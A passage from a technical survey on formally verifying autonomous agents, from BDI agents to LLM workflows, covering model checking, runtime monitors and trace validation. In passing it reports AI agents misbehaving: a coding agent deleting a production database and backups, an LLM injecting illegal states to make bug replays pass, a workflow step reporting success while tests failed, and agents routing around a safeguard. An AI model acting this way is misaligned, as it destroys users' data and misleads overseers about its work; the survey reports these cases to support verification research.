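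- the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square;
- it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there;
- the person does not move.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. AJPF's result then implies that the robot eventually believes it is in the person's square. The assumption about movement means that this belief is true, and the assumption about sensors means that the robot then believes it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition. The robot therefore finds the person. The proof would fail if the person could move, because the robot might never be in the same square as the person.

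The assumption about movement is slightly too strong for the published program, which records that the robot is in a square just *before* calling the action that drives it there, so the robot briefly believes it is somewhere it has not reached. Read literally, the assumption is false on every run in which the robot moves, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those runs. A weaker assumption, that the robot eventually reaches any square it believes it is in, would repair the proof.

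Verification can be split in the same way when a proof about the physics already exists. Loos and colleagues had proved that cars with adaptive cruise control do not collide if each accelerates only at a safe distance from the car in front. AJPF therefore had to show only that the agent never accelerates unless it believes the distance is safe. The agent would still pass if the calculation of that distance left out the car's reaction time.

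### A satellite in low Earth orbit

The team's main case study is a Gwendolen agent that flies a satellite to the middle of a line formation. The satellite has three thrusters, x, y and z, each with a spare fuel line. The agent requests a route from the control software, follows it, and switches fuel lines if a thruster breaks.

| Assumptions | What AJPF proved | Thrusters that can break | States | Time |
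|---|---|---|---|---|
| a requested route eventually arrives; carrying it out eventually leads to the position | the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| carrying out a route eventually leads to the position | it eventually believes it is in position, or never believes it has a route | none | 33 | 10 s |
| a requested route eventually arrives | it eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes a thruster is broken | x, y, z | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
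| both from the first row; switching lines eventually repairs x; a break in x never leads to an abort | it eventually believes it is holding its position | x | 2,890 | 7 min |

The last row covers only thruster x because adding the assumptions for y and z made the property's automaton too large to build in reasonable time. Concluding that the satellite really is in the middle also requires assuming that it is there whenever it believes it is.

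The assumption about aborts is meant to express that every break is repairable, but it refers to the agent's own decision to abort. If a bug made the agent abort after every repairable break, each of those runs would violate the assumption, so the property would still hold. An assumption about the fuel lines themselves would avoid this problem.

Checking did uncover real gaps in the program, even though the team had already tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that caused hardware failures, and on physical satellites in a laboratory. AJPF found cases in which information changed faster than the plans allowed for, such as a thruster that broke again after a repair or broke after the agent had already aborted. The team added plans for these cases.

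### LISA, an agent designed for its model

True-or-false assumptions do not suit a sensor that is right 98% of the time. In LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent), the programmer writes such probabilities into the agent program, and a translator generates a PRISM model of the agent and its environment together. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, started from Jason and simplified it:

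- Goals are no longer separate from beliefs.
- In each cycle, the agent handles every event and executes the next action of every active plan. It therefore has no event or intention to select, only a plan for each event.
- A plan cannot run twice in parallel, so a single number records how far it has got.

These changes shrink the model but also alter the agent's behaviour. A robot with one plan for delivering and another for flashing a light would advance both in the same cycle under LISA, but only one under Jason, so a result about a LISA agent does not carry over to a Jason agent with the same plans.

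A LISA state consists of the current beliefs, the current events and the position in each plan, all of which are finite. Izzo and colleagues assume known probabilities for percepts, including action feedback, which reports whether an action succeeded. Under this assumption, they prove that the system is a discrete-time Markov chain if no two plans have the same triggering condition, and otherwise a Markov decision process in which the free choice is which plan to select.

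The condition for a Markov chain is too weak as stated. A triggering condition consists of an event and a context, and two different contexts can both be true. For example, the contexts of the warehouse robot's two delivery plans are both true when its battery is low and the aisle is clear. The proof requires that at most one plan be applicable to each event in any state. The theorem about decision processes doesn't have this problem, because it allows for a choice of plan.

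A Matlab script writes the PRISM file, with one variable for each belief and each plan. The theorems do not cover the script. The file also contains countdowns that are not part of the state in the theorems. They are necessary because, if feedback takes five cycles, its chance of arriving in the next cycle depends on how many cycles have already passed.

The test case was an unmanned vessel that searches an area of sea for mines. Its program had ten plans, four percepts and five kinds of action feedback. PRISM calculated the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps:

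| Version | States | Time to build | Time to check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | 270,268 | 38 s | 1.9 s | 0.6357 |
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |

Readers can learn little about a real vessel from the result's four decimal places. The inputs include a probability of 0.5 that the sea becomes too rough and a probability of 0.6 that the operators then tell the vessel to continue, and Izzo and colleagues give no source for either. More cautious operators would change the result even if the agent stayed the same.

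Izzo and colleagues also propose querying the finished model while the agent runs. Whenever several plans apply, the agent would use PRISM to find which is most likely to succeed, so its decisions would depend directly on the assumed probabilities.

### Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

If assumptions are written down, software can test them after deployment. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a single set of written assumptions to generate both a constrained environment for AJPF and a run-time monitor. The monitor is a program that reads each new belief and action and reports any that the assumptions exclude.

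An assumption can be that one belief occurs only while another holds, that one belief comes before another, or that an action causes a belief. For a car with cruise control, Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. They checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes it is safe or is braking. The assumptions reduced the model from 7,378 states to 2,947 and the checking time from about 12 minutes to 4.5.

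They then changed the program so that the car no longer overrode its driver. The property now failed in the unconstrained environment but still held in the constrained one. In a traffic simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could make the car crash, which the constrained model had excluded. The monitor reported a violation when the car accelerated unsafely.

The assumption about the speed limit is strange for cruise control, because the agent's purpose is to reach the limit without the driver's help. The constrained model leaves out every run in which the agent reaches the limit before the driver first uses the accelerator. In normal use the monitor would report these runs, so the engineers would at least learn that their assumption was wrong.

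In a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, AJPF ran out of memory without assumptions, but with nine assumptions it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that the command to open the camera mast makes the rover believe the mast is open. When Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail, the monitor reported the violation only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The assumption sets no time limit, so until then the belief could still have arrived. If the rover had issued no further command, the monitor would not have reported the violation.

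The monitor took well under a millisecond per event in both studies. But it can raise false alarms, because it reads changes one at a time while the environment model changes all percepts at once. Suppose the driver stops accelerating just as conditions become unsafe. The model allows this, but if the monitor receives the loss of the belief "safe" first, it reports that the driver is accelerating unsafely.

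### What a monitor can establish

A genuine violation shows that the verification no longer covers the current run. The agent may still behave well, since its plans may cope with the unexpected situation. If a monitor instead checks the verified property, a violation can refute the verdict. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) notes that this works for LTL but is less straightforward for claims that a group of agents has a strategy to reach some goal. One failed run does not show that every strategy would fail.

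When the monitor reports nothing, the events so far are consistent with the assumptions, but a violation could still occur in the next second. The agent's beliefs could also be false, because the monitor reads the output of the abstraction engine, not the world. For example, a sensor that always reports a clear road can satisfy every assumption about the order of beliefs. Checking whether the agent follows its model is a separate task that requires comparing its logs with that model.

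A monitor cannot check "eventually" assumptions. Most of the satellite's assumptions have this form, and a requested route that has not arrived after an hour could still arrive later. Ferrando and colleagues describe a variant of LTL for monitoring that has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. The monitor for business software agents in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) also uses this verdict and advances a watchdog counter each time it occurs, though it checks the agent's safety rather than assumptions about its environment. For the satellite, engineers could monitor a deadline instead, such as one minute for a route. A route that arrives within a minute also arrives eventually, so the original proof would still apply.

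A monitor can also report a violation too late. *Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes between violations that a monitor can still correct, for example by blocking the agent's next action, and those that no later step can repair, such as a sent email. An unsafe acceleration may be either kind, depending on how close the next car is, so the monitor needs a failsafe that can act on its report.

The monitor is also software, so it can contain errors. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes developers who could not verify their monitors for a research vehicle because a proof would have required a model of ROS, the software framework the vehicle ran on.

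## Models of agents built on large language models

An environment model leaves percepts to a free choice because the agent program does not determine them. When an agent is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, the program similarly does not settle the agent's next action. The programmer supplies instructions and tools, but the text the network generates determines the action.

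### Rules for the code, none for the network

Here is a warehouse robot built with LangGraph, a Python framework that connects an agent's steps into a graph:

```
g.add_node("choose", choose)     # asks the network what to do
g.add_node("scan", scan)         # looks down the aisle
g.add_node("move", move)         # drives down the aisle
g.add_edge(START, "choose")
g.add_conditional_edges("choose", route, {"scan": "scan", "move": "move"})
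g.add_edge("scan", "choose")
g.add_edge("move", END)
```

The `choose` step sends the network its instructions and a record of everything so far. The network should output `scan` or `move`, and the function `route` turns that output into the name of the next step.

Most of this workflow has a semantics. The framework runs `choose` after `scan` and stops after `move`, and one could write both as rules like those for AgentSpeak. But `choose` itself has no such rule. The network computes probabilities for possible continuations of its input, but nobody can read from its weights which actions can follow which inputs. An instruction such as "always scan first" makes one answer more likely without excluding the other. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) contrasts this with a `for` loop, which runs n times because the language runtime guarantees it.

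The configuration is also much larger than an AgentSpeak agent's. It includes the network's whole text context, which consists of the instructions, earlier answers and tool results. Each scan adds to this text, so the robot never returns to an earlier state. Even the same starting prompt doesn't determine the steps an agent takes. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an agent that answers questions about code reached the same answer through different steps in two runs from the same prompt.

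### How Agentproof extracts a graph

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, verify the surrounding code and leave the network's text out. Their tool reads workflows from four frameworks:

| Framework | How developers describe a workflow | What the extractor does |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | calls that add nodes and edges | reads the compiled graph |
| CrewAI | a list of tasks and a process type | makes a node per task, then links them in sequence or through a manager |
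| AutoGen | a team of agents that take turns | adds an edge for each possible change of speaker |
| Google ADK | nested sequential, parallel and loop agents | flattens the nesting into one graph |

The result always has the form G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f). V and E are the nodes and edges. κ_V gives each node a kind, such as "tool", "LLM", "router" or "human", and κ_E labels each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or loop. T lists the tools at each node, v₀ is the entry and V_f contains the exits. The robot's graph has five nodes: its three steps, an entry and an exit.

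Agentproof then runs six structural checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | the entry has a path to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | every node the entry can reach has a path to some exit |
| Dead ends | every node except an exit has an outgoing edge |
| Router shape | every edge out of a router is conditional |
| Human gate | at least one node represents a person |
| Tool declaration | every tool node names a tool |

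The robot fails only the human gate check, which is weak because a human node anywhere in the graph satisfies it. A stricter optional version removes all human nodes and tests whether the entry can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, some path to the tool avoids human review.

Passing the reverse reachability check also doesn't prove that the agent will leave a loop. From `scan` the robot can return to `choose` and go on to `move`, so the check passes, but a network that always answers `scan` would never leave the loop. The check proves that the graph has a path out, but the graph is an over-approximation, so the running agent may not have that path. A failed check is more informative, because if the graph contains every possible transition and has no way out of a loop, the agent has no way out either.

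### Policies as automata

Developers can also write policies about the order of events. The policy language has seven forms, including `G !a` (a never happens) and `a -> F b` (b must follow a). Agentproof compiles each policy into a finite automaton, then explores pairs of a graph node and an automaton state, starting from the entry. It reports a violation if it can reach a pair whose automaton state is "violated".

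One of the sample policies requires human review of every drafted email:

```
tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review

idle     --draft-->   waiting
waiting  --review-->  idle
waiting  --draft-->   violated
```

If a workflow drafts an email, sends it and exits, the automaton ends in "waiting", which is not a violation, so the policy passes even though nobody reviewed the email. It would fail in ordinary temporal logic. Xavier and colleagues report that their static analysis found a missing review after `draft_email`. The automaton printed in the paper would reach a violation only after a second draft, so either that workflow has a loop or the code is stricter than the paper.

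The language also has no direct way to say that one event may happen only *after* another. The sample policy for approving deployments is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which a workflow can satisfy by deploying first and asking for approval later.

### Results on 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each and deliberately included defects. Agentproof found all the structural defects, which affected five workflows: two dead ends, an unreachable exit, a malformed router and a tool node without a tool. Ten workflows had no human gate. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 with one false positive for the check for missing gates, which implies three confirmed findings and leaves six that the annotators considered arguable.

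The paper also tested 15 policies on the graphs and on ten random traces per workflow. The missing review was the only violation found in the graphs but not in the traces. The structural checks were fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

These results show that the checks work on graphs with known defects, but not how common such defects are, as the paper acknowledges, or whether the graphs match running agents.

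### What extraction can miss

The paper defines a correct extractor as one whose graph has exactly the workflow's steps and permitted transitions. It tests this property but doesn't prove it. On 27 test cases built from simplified stand-ins for the frameworks, the extractors recovered every node and edge. Real projects are more varied, and some of the extraction relies on guesswork. In LangGraph, for example, Agentproof recognises a human node by the word "human" in its name, so a step called `humanize_text` would presumably be classified as human review.

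In LangGraph, a function picks the next destination at run time, and the destinations it returns may not match the separately written list of possible ones. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mismatch in LangChain, a widely used agent library. After certain tool calls, the routing function returned `model`, which was missing from the list in the default configuration, and the program crashed. A graph built from the list alone omits this transition. Workflows can also change while they run, for instance by adding an agent, and the old graph then no longer applies.

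**Tool effects and permissions** are also missing, because a tool node holds only the tool's name. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups while trying to fix a configuration error. Its credential had too many privileges, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. A graph with a node labelled "run command" would not show that the command could reach the database.

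Retries cause a related problem. If the framework calls `move` again after a time-out, the robot may drive twice, even though the graph records only one node visit.

**Shared memory** doesn't appear in Agentproof's graph. Leaving it out doesn't rule out any order of steps, because Agentproof treats every conditional edge as possible, but it means the graph can't show data loss. In an example workflow from NVIDIA, parallel steps wrote summaries to one shared variable without a rule for merging them, so one summary could overwrite another.

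**Parallel steps** can invalidate the policy check. Suppose two parallel branches each draft an email, and a person reviews both afterwards. The agent's run is draft, draft, review, which violates the review policy above. But Agentproof defines a trace as a single path through the graph, and each path contains only one draft followed by a review. Xavier and colleagues argue that the check is safe because the graph's paths include all the agent's runs, but the argument as published fails for parallel branches.

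It can also fail for a node with several tools. According to the paper, such a node emits an event for each tool, so a node with both `draft_email` and `human_review` satisfies the policy even if the network calls only `draft_email`.

### The network as an oracle

To verify the workflow without predicting the network, one can treat the network as an oracle, a component that may return any permitted output each time the program calls it. For the robot, this turns `choose` into a free choice:

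```
choose --> scan --> choose
choose --> move --> end
```

| Property | Verdict | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| the robot executes `move` at most once | holds | none |
| the robot never moves before scanning | fails | choose, move |
| the robot eventually moves | fails | choose, scan, choose, scan, … |

The first verdict holds for any network, including one that is badly trained or that an attacker has manipulated, because the model contains every answer the network could give. But the verdict also depends on the code around the network. If the framework retries `move`, the model needs a transition for the retry too.

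The model must also include outputs that the developer didn't intend. Suppose the network outputs `wait`, for which the workflow has no route, and the program stops with an error. A checker whose model included only `scan` and `move` would wrongly confirm that the robot never stops before it has moved. Because this is an "always" property, leaving out an output makes the checker miss a fault.

The second verdict may be a false alarm, since a network with clear instructions might scan first every time. Testing can support this but can't prove it for every possible context. Replaying the counterexample, the usual check for a false alarm, is inconclusive because the network may answer differently next time. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how many false alarms their open conditional edges cause. A developer can avoid the question by changing the code so that `START` leads to `scan` and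 only then to `choose`, which makes the property hold whatever the network answers.

The third verdict is typical of workflows with loops. Unless the code forces an exit, an oracle can always return an answer that continues the loop. Assuming that the network will eventually return `move` would remove the counterexample, but it would also assume most of what needs proving. A limit of three scans in the code makes it provable that the workflow eventually ends, but not that the robot eventually delivers if the workflow gives up at the limit. Runaway loops do occur in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a run that cost $47,000 because two steps kept passing control to each other, though that code contained no exit.

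Papers differ on what the oracle covers. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) puts everything the program can't determine into one sequence, including network outputs, random numbers, human decisions, clock readings and the order in which agents act. Each request takes the next element of the sequence. A proof that holds for every such sequence covers all these sources of variation.

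*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) instead treats the network as an arbitrary function that either returns a value of a fixed type or fails to return one. This assumes that the network always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose the robot asks twice whether the aisle is clear and runs special code if the answers differ. That code never runs in this model, so a fault in it goes unnoticed. The paper suggests storing and reusing answers where a program needs determinism, which would make the assumption true.

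### Querying the network or recording its runs

A checker can avoid many false alarms by querying the actual network. The method in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* starts from a Markov decision process for the environment. At each state it reaches, it gives the network a description of the state, takes the action the network returns, and expands only the states that action can lead to. The checker Storm then computes exact results for the resulting Markov chain.

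The results are exact only if the network receives the current state without any history and a fixed random seed makes its answers repeatable. Most LLM agents keep a history. If each of ten steps can add any one of 20 tool results to the context, there are about ten trillion contexts to query. A new version of the network would also require a new model.

Other methods build a model from what an agent has already produced. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a neural network translates one written plan into a Kripke structure, which the model checker NuSMV checks against temporal logic formulas. The result applies only to that plan, and the agent may write a different one for the same task or depart from the plan while carrying it out.

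*ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from many sampled runs and uses it to predict violations while an agent is working. The states of the chain are those that occurred in the samples. The method offers a statistical guarantee:

```
Pr( |estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε )  ≥  1 − δ
```

With ε = 0.01, an estimate of zero is compatible with a violation in one run out of 200. Rare behaviour may not appear in the samples at all. If the robot skips its scan in one run out of 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 sampled runs include no skipped scans. The guarantee also assumes that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen states. If the network becomes more likely to skip a scan after a long conversation, a state that records only the robot's position can't represent the change.

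Recorded runs can also become outdated when a developer adds a safeguard. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment with agents that carry out customer transactions. A safeguard stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but they switched to unsafe routes that it didn't cover. In most settings, they finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a safety violation. A model learned before the safeguard was added might contain none of those routes, whereas an oracle model would contain them if it had all the tools.

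### What Lean4Agent proves

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, describe each step of a workflow by a contract and check in Lean, a proof assistant, that the contracts fit together. A contract has a precondition, which must hold before the step, and a postcondition, which should hold afterwards. For the robot, two of them might be:

```
scan   postcondition:  report is valid JSON with a field "clear"
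move   precondition:   report has a field "clear"
```

The method has three layers. The first checks the graph's structure, including whether steps read only variables that earlier steps have written. The second checks that every precondition follows from earlier postconditions. If `scan` were supposed to write a field called `blocked`, this check would fail at `move`. The third examines recorded runs to find the step that broke its contract.

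The second layer also tracks which earlier text each step can see, a part of the configuration that Agentproof ignores. In one workflow, a step had to verify a software fix using evidence from earlier steps, but it ran without access to the earlier conversation. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about research papers, 21 failed the full second layer, but only 8 failed once the researchers removed such checks on the workflow as a whole.

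The proofs depend on an assumption called LLMExec, which in simplified notation states:

```
for every step and every state s:
    if precondition(s), then there is a state s' with postcondition(s, s')
```

The assumption is only that a good outcome of the step exists, not that every run produces one. A network that wrote a valid report once in a thousand attempts would satisfy it. So even if the assumption is true, the proof shows only that the workflow's design is consistent, meaning that if each step meets its contract, the next step has what it needs. It doesn't establish that a run of the workflow will meet its contracts.

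The Lean code printed in the paper is also inconsistent, because it states the assumption as an axiom about any step with any postcondition. If a step's precondition is always true and its postcondition is always false, the axiom implies that some state satisfies "false", and Lean can prove any statement from that contradiction. This doesn't make the published verdicts wrong, since checking whether one list of conditions follows from another doesn't require such a step. But the axiom should apply only to postconditions that some state can satisfy.

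A language model derives the contracts from each step's written instructions. Wang and colleagues start the formal part after this stage. They reviewed 1,460 conditions in 12 workflows by hand and found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Most of the errors made a condition too permissive, and correcting them changed no verdict.

The main experiment compared three workflows that passed the second layer with three that failed, on each of two benchmarks and with five networks. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58% on average and the failing ones 43%. Three workflows per group is a small sample, but a repair experiment supports the result. Giving the steps of one failing workflow access to earlier conversation raised its score from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2.

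This is good evidence that the checks find harmful design flaws, but not that the contracts describe what the network does. Workflows that passed the checks still failed on about 42% of the problems. In one recorded run, a step that was supposed to establish that a fix worked reported success while tests were still failing, so its behavior didn't match its contract. The third layer caught this, but only after the run.

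### Measured mismatches

None of these papers reports how often a running agent makes a transition that is missing from its extracted graph. The closest figures come from Chen and colleagues, whose tool, APSIS, extracts a more detailed graph from six frameworks. The graph includes shared variables, rules for merging parallel writes, required inputs and how each framework schedules steps. APSIS assumes that a router can choose any of its known destinations and that any route the tool can't determine is unsafe. It uses twelve patterns to define which configurations count as bugs.

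The test set contained 135 workflows with a reported bug, each paired with its corrected version:

| Method | Share of bugs found | Share of corrected workflows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

Using only the patterns that depend on the graph's structure, APSIS found 50% of the bugs. To detect another 46, it needed information that a plain graph of nodes and edges doesn't contain. This suggests that checking a graph as simple as Agentproof's would miss many real faults, though the comparison did not include Agentproof.

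APSIS still missed 22 of the 135 bugs, so a workflow may contain bugs even when APSIS reports none. The overall figures don't separate misses caused by faulty extraction from those caused by a missing pattern. The test set also included only bugs that are visible in the workflow's static structure, so APSIS must be able to detect a smaller share of all failures. It did find 36 previously unknown bugs in real projects, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them.

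Errors in an agent's written instructions are harder to evaluate, because their effect depends on the network. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular tasks. The number of inconsistencies in a skill did not reliably predict how much worse an agent performed. Some inconsistencies were in parts that the agent never reached. When an agent reached one, weaker networks often followed the faulty instruction, while stronger ones worked around it. A model that assumes the agent follows its written instructions can therefore be fairly accurate for one network and wrong for another with the same skill files.

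## Testing a model against the running program

Few translators for agent languages come with an equivalence proof, and a large language model has no written semantics on which to base one. Where there is no proof, engineers can still run the program and look for differences from the model. They have four main procedures for this:

| Procedure | Input | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample replay | a run of the model that violates a property | the same violation in the program, or the point where the program departs from the run | runs missing from the model |
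| Trace validation | the model and a log of a real run | "accepted", or the first log entry the model cannot match | runs that nobody logged, and extra runs in the model |
| Model-based testing | the model | tests with expected results, which the program passes or fails | situations missing from the model |
| Interpreter comparison | one agent program, two interpreters and a script of percepts | the first cycle in which the interpreters differ | mistakes that both share, and situations missing from the script |

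### Replaying a counterexample

For the warehouse robot, the checker returns the run s0, s2, s4. To replay it, an engineer runs the program in a simulator and drops a pallet in the aisle during `load`. The robot then moves, which shows that the program itself has the fault.

In a test, the engineer should control only what the environment controls. In the low-battery counterexample, the robot skips recharging, which never happens under Jason's default plan selection. Replacing the selection function would reproduce that run, but the test would then be running a different agent.

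In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to a tool in which a large language model writes formal models of existing software, checks them and replays the violations. The formal models are in TLA+, a specification language that describes a system by its variables and the actions that change them. During replay, Specula may call the program's public interface, add pauses to control timing, and set up conditions that could really occur, such as a value left over from a crash. It must not load an illegal state or change the program's logic. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage, and in six cases Sonnet broke the rule by injecting illegal states to make the replay succeed.

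Specula replays violations only after the model has passed trace validation. Across 48 systems, 47.5% of the violations that entered replay were real bugs, and 48.8% came from errors in the model or the property. Passing trace validation therefore does not rule out such errors.

A failed replay is hard to interpret, because the run may be impossible or the engineer may have failed to force the right timing. The checker finds no violation in the atomic-plan model of the robot, which treats `load` and `move` as one step, so the engineer has nothing to replay.

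### Checking logs against the model

Suppose the robot's interpreter writes one log entry per cycle, after the latest percepts have arrived. A pallet falls during loading:

```
1:  obstacle = false   moved = false
2:  obstacle = true    moved = false
3:  obstacle = true    moved = true
```

The five-state model matches this log with the run s0, s2, s4. The atomic-plan model has only two states, m0 and m1, and `obstacle` is false in both. Entry 1 matches m0, but entry 2 has no match, so trace validation rejects the model.

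Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, define acceptance as follows. Let S be the finite runs of the model, and T the finite runs that agree with the log, with any values at all for variables the log omits. The model accepts the log if

```
S ∩ T ≠ ∅
```

If the robot's log omitted `obstacle`, T would include a run in which no pallet falls. The atomic-plan model would then accept the log, provided the model can stay in m0 for one entry, as TLA+ allows.

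Their method has four steps:

1. Add calls to the program that record changes to chosen variables and, optionally, the name of the current action.
2. Merge the logs of all processes in order of their timestamps.
3. Restrict each action in the model so that it can happen only if it fits the current log entry.
4. Let TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, explore the restricted model. If some path reaches the last entry, the model accepts the log. Otherwise, the longest matching path shows where to start looking for the discrepancy.

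Cirstea and colleagues tried this on ordinary distributed software: a two-phase commit protocol for transactions, a key-value store, an algorithm that detects when all nodes have finished, two implementations of the Raft protocol (which keeps copies of a log consistent across servers), and Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF). They found discrepancies in every case, and these were of three kinds.

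Trace validation reliably caught a program error in a transaction manager that counted "prepared" messages instead of recording who sent them. If a participant resent its message after a time-out, the manager could count it twice and commit too early.

**Overly strict models.** In the program that detects termination, a node could send an ordinary message to itself, which the model ruled out.

A program and its model can divide the same work into different steps. The model of the same algorithm passed a token between nodes in one step, while the program logged sending and receiving it separately. In Raft implementations, a server may update its term (a counter of election rounds) and append log entries together, which the model treats as two steps.

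The largest study, on CCF, combined trace validation with replay. The team wrote a model from the source code and corrected it until it accepted logs from the existing tests. Checking the corrected model revealed serious safety violations, and new tests based on the counterexamples confirmed previously unknown problems in the program.

Detailed logs also reduce the computation needed for the check. For two-phase commit with 16 participants, TLC explored 91 states when the log recorded all variables and events. When the log recorded only event names, depth-first search explored about 557,000 states, and breadth-first search did not finish within an hour.

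Most of the method should carry over to agent interpreters, although none of these programs is one. Jason is written in Java, the language the logging library supports, and its reasoning cycle has regular points for logging. Checking a log of a robot that drives home after a failed unloading would reveal that a model built from Jason's 2010 rules does not match the program. Checking a log in which robot 2 reaches Location 5 first would have revealed the mismatch between vGOAL's interpreter and its checker.

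The engineers would have to log the remaining plan steps as well as the beliefs, or TLC could fill in any plan that fits the log. They would also have to decide which steps of the reasoning cycle count as one step of the model. Like a run-time monitor, trace validation cannot determine whether an "eventually" property holds.

### A wrong model that accepts every log

Suppose a team logs 20 deliveries, and no pallet falls during any of them. Every log looks like this:

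```
1:  obstacle = false   moved = false
2:  obstacle = false   moved = false
3:  obstacle = false   moved = true
```

The atomic-plan model accepts all 20 logs, and the checker then wrongly reports that the robot never moves while believing there is an obstacle. If a pallet falls during one in ten loadings, there is a 12% chance that no pallet falls in 20 deliveries.

A model can also accept logs because it allows too much. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) wrote a deliberately wrong model of a lock, in which any thread may end up holding the lock after one thread acquires it. All 28 recorded transitions passed when the model only had to allow the real outcome, but just 11 passed when it had to allow that outcome and no other. The stricter test suits deterministic systems, but it would reject the correct robot model, because s0 has two legitimate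 successors.

Deliberately breaking a correct model shows which errors a test can detect with a given set of logs. When Dubray changed a correct lock model so that releasing the lock did nothing, the test failed on exactly the 11 recorded releases. The robot's team could similarly delete s2 from the five-state model. If all 20 logs still passed, the team would know that the logs provide no evidence about pallets that fall during loading. *TLA-Prover* (2026) argues that such mutation tests separate meaningful specifications from trivial ones.

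### Generating tests from the model

A test generator selects runs of the model, for example enough to cover every transition, and turns each into a test. Two runs cover the robot's five-state model:

| Test | What the simulator does | Expected actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps the aisle clear | `load`, `move` |
| 2 | drops a pallet during `load` | `load`, `move` |

The second test creates the situation that the 20 logged deliveries missed. The robot passes it by driving at the pallet, because the expected result comes from the model, not a safety requirement. The generator would produce only the first test from the atomic-plan model, and the robot passes that test too. A model with free choices accepts several results, so the low-battery robot would pass whether or not it recharged.

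Researchers have also used BDI agents as models for generating tests of other software. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) uses them to test robots that work with people. Some agents represent the robot's code, its sensors and its surroundings, and "verification agents" send them beliefs that trigger plans. Each run of these agents produces an abstract test, which then drives a simulated environment around the real robot code. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) cites work on testing BDI agents themselves, which checks whether an agent forms correct beliefs, triggers the right plan for the context and sends messages at the right time. A verification model could supply the expected result for each of these checks.

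### Running two interpreters side by side

A team that checks an agent on one interpreter and deploys it on another can run the same program on both and compare the runs cycle by cycle. This addresses Yang and Holvoet's concern about the faithfulness of AIL interpreters.

The robot that tries to unload after `move` fails can behave differently on current versions of Jason and on an AIL interpreter that follows Jason's 2010 rules. If the script makes both `move` and `unload` fail, the robot stays put on the AIL interpreter but drives home on current Jason. The two behave identically when no action fails, so a team has to write scripts for failures, blocked plans and simultaneous events.

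Some differences are harmless. For example, one interpreter may pick the first applicable plan and the other a random one, when the rules allow both. The team can make both interpreters choose the same way, or collect many runs and compare the sets of outcomes, as Stocker did for Brahms. Agreement is weaker evidence if one interpreter is based on the other, as with the two AgentSpeak translators.

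### Validating each translation

Translation validation, a method from compiler research, checks each translation separately instead of proving the translator correct. After every translation, engineers run a second tool, the validator, on the program, the generated model and usually a proposed relation between their states. The validator either confirms that the relation is a simulation or bisimulation, or reports a step that has no match. The translator may contain errors, as long as they do not affect the program being translated.

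A validator given the robot's program and the atomic-plan model would stop at the step from s0 to s2. Given vGOAL's model of the robot with three deliveries, it could confirm a simulation but not a bisimulation, because that model can skip a delivery.

Since matching is undecidable in general, every validator will leave some programs undecided. Comparing all configurations can also take as long as building the model. Comparing the program's text with the model's would be faster. The AgentSpeak(F) translator turns each plan into a procedure, and a tool could check that the delivery procedure requests `load` first and `move` second. The code for the reasoning cycle is the same for every program, so it would need only one proof. Both methods depend on the validator's own version of the language's rules being correct.

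It is unclear whether anyone has applied translation validation to an agent language. The published accounts of the AgentSpeak(F), Brahms, meta-APL and vGOAL translators describe no such step. Stocker's comparisons of Brahms with Spin come closest, but they cover only selected runs of a scenario, and a validator has to account for all of the scenario's runs.

### Models written by language models

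A language model can write a verification model straight from source code. It may write a different one each time, so a proof about one translator is no substitute for testing each model. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, test this ability on eleven systems, none of them an agent interpreter. They range from a spinlock, a simple lock in an operating system, to the Raft implementation in Etcd, a distributed key-value store. Each generated TLA+ model receives four scores:

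| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
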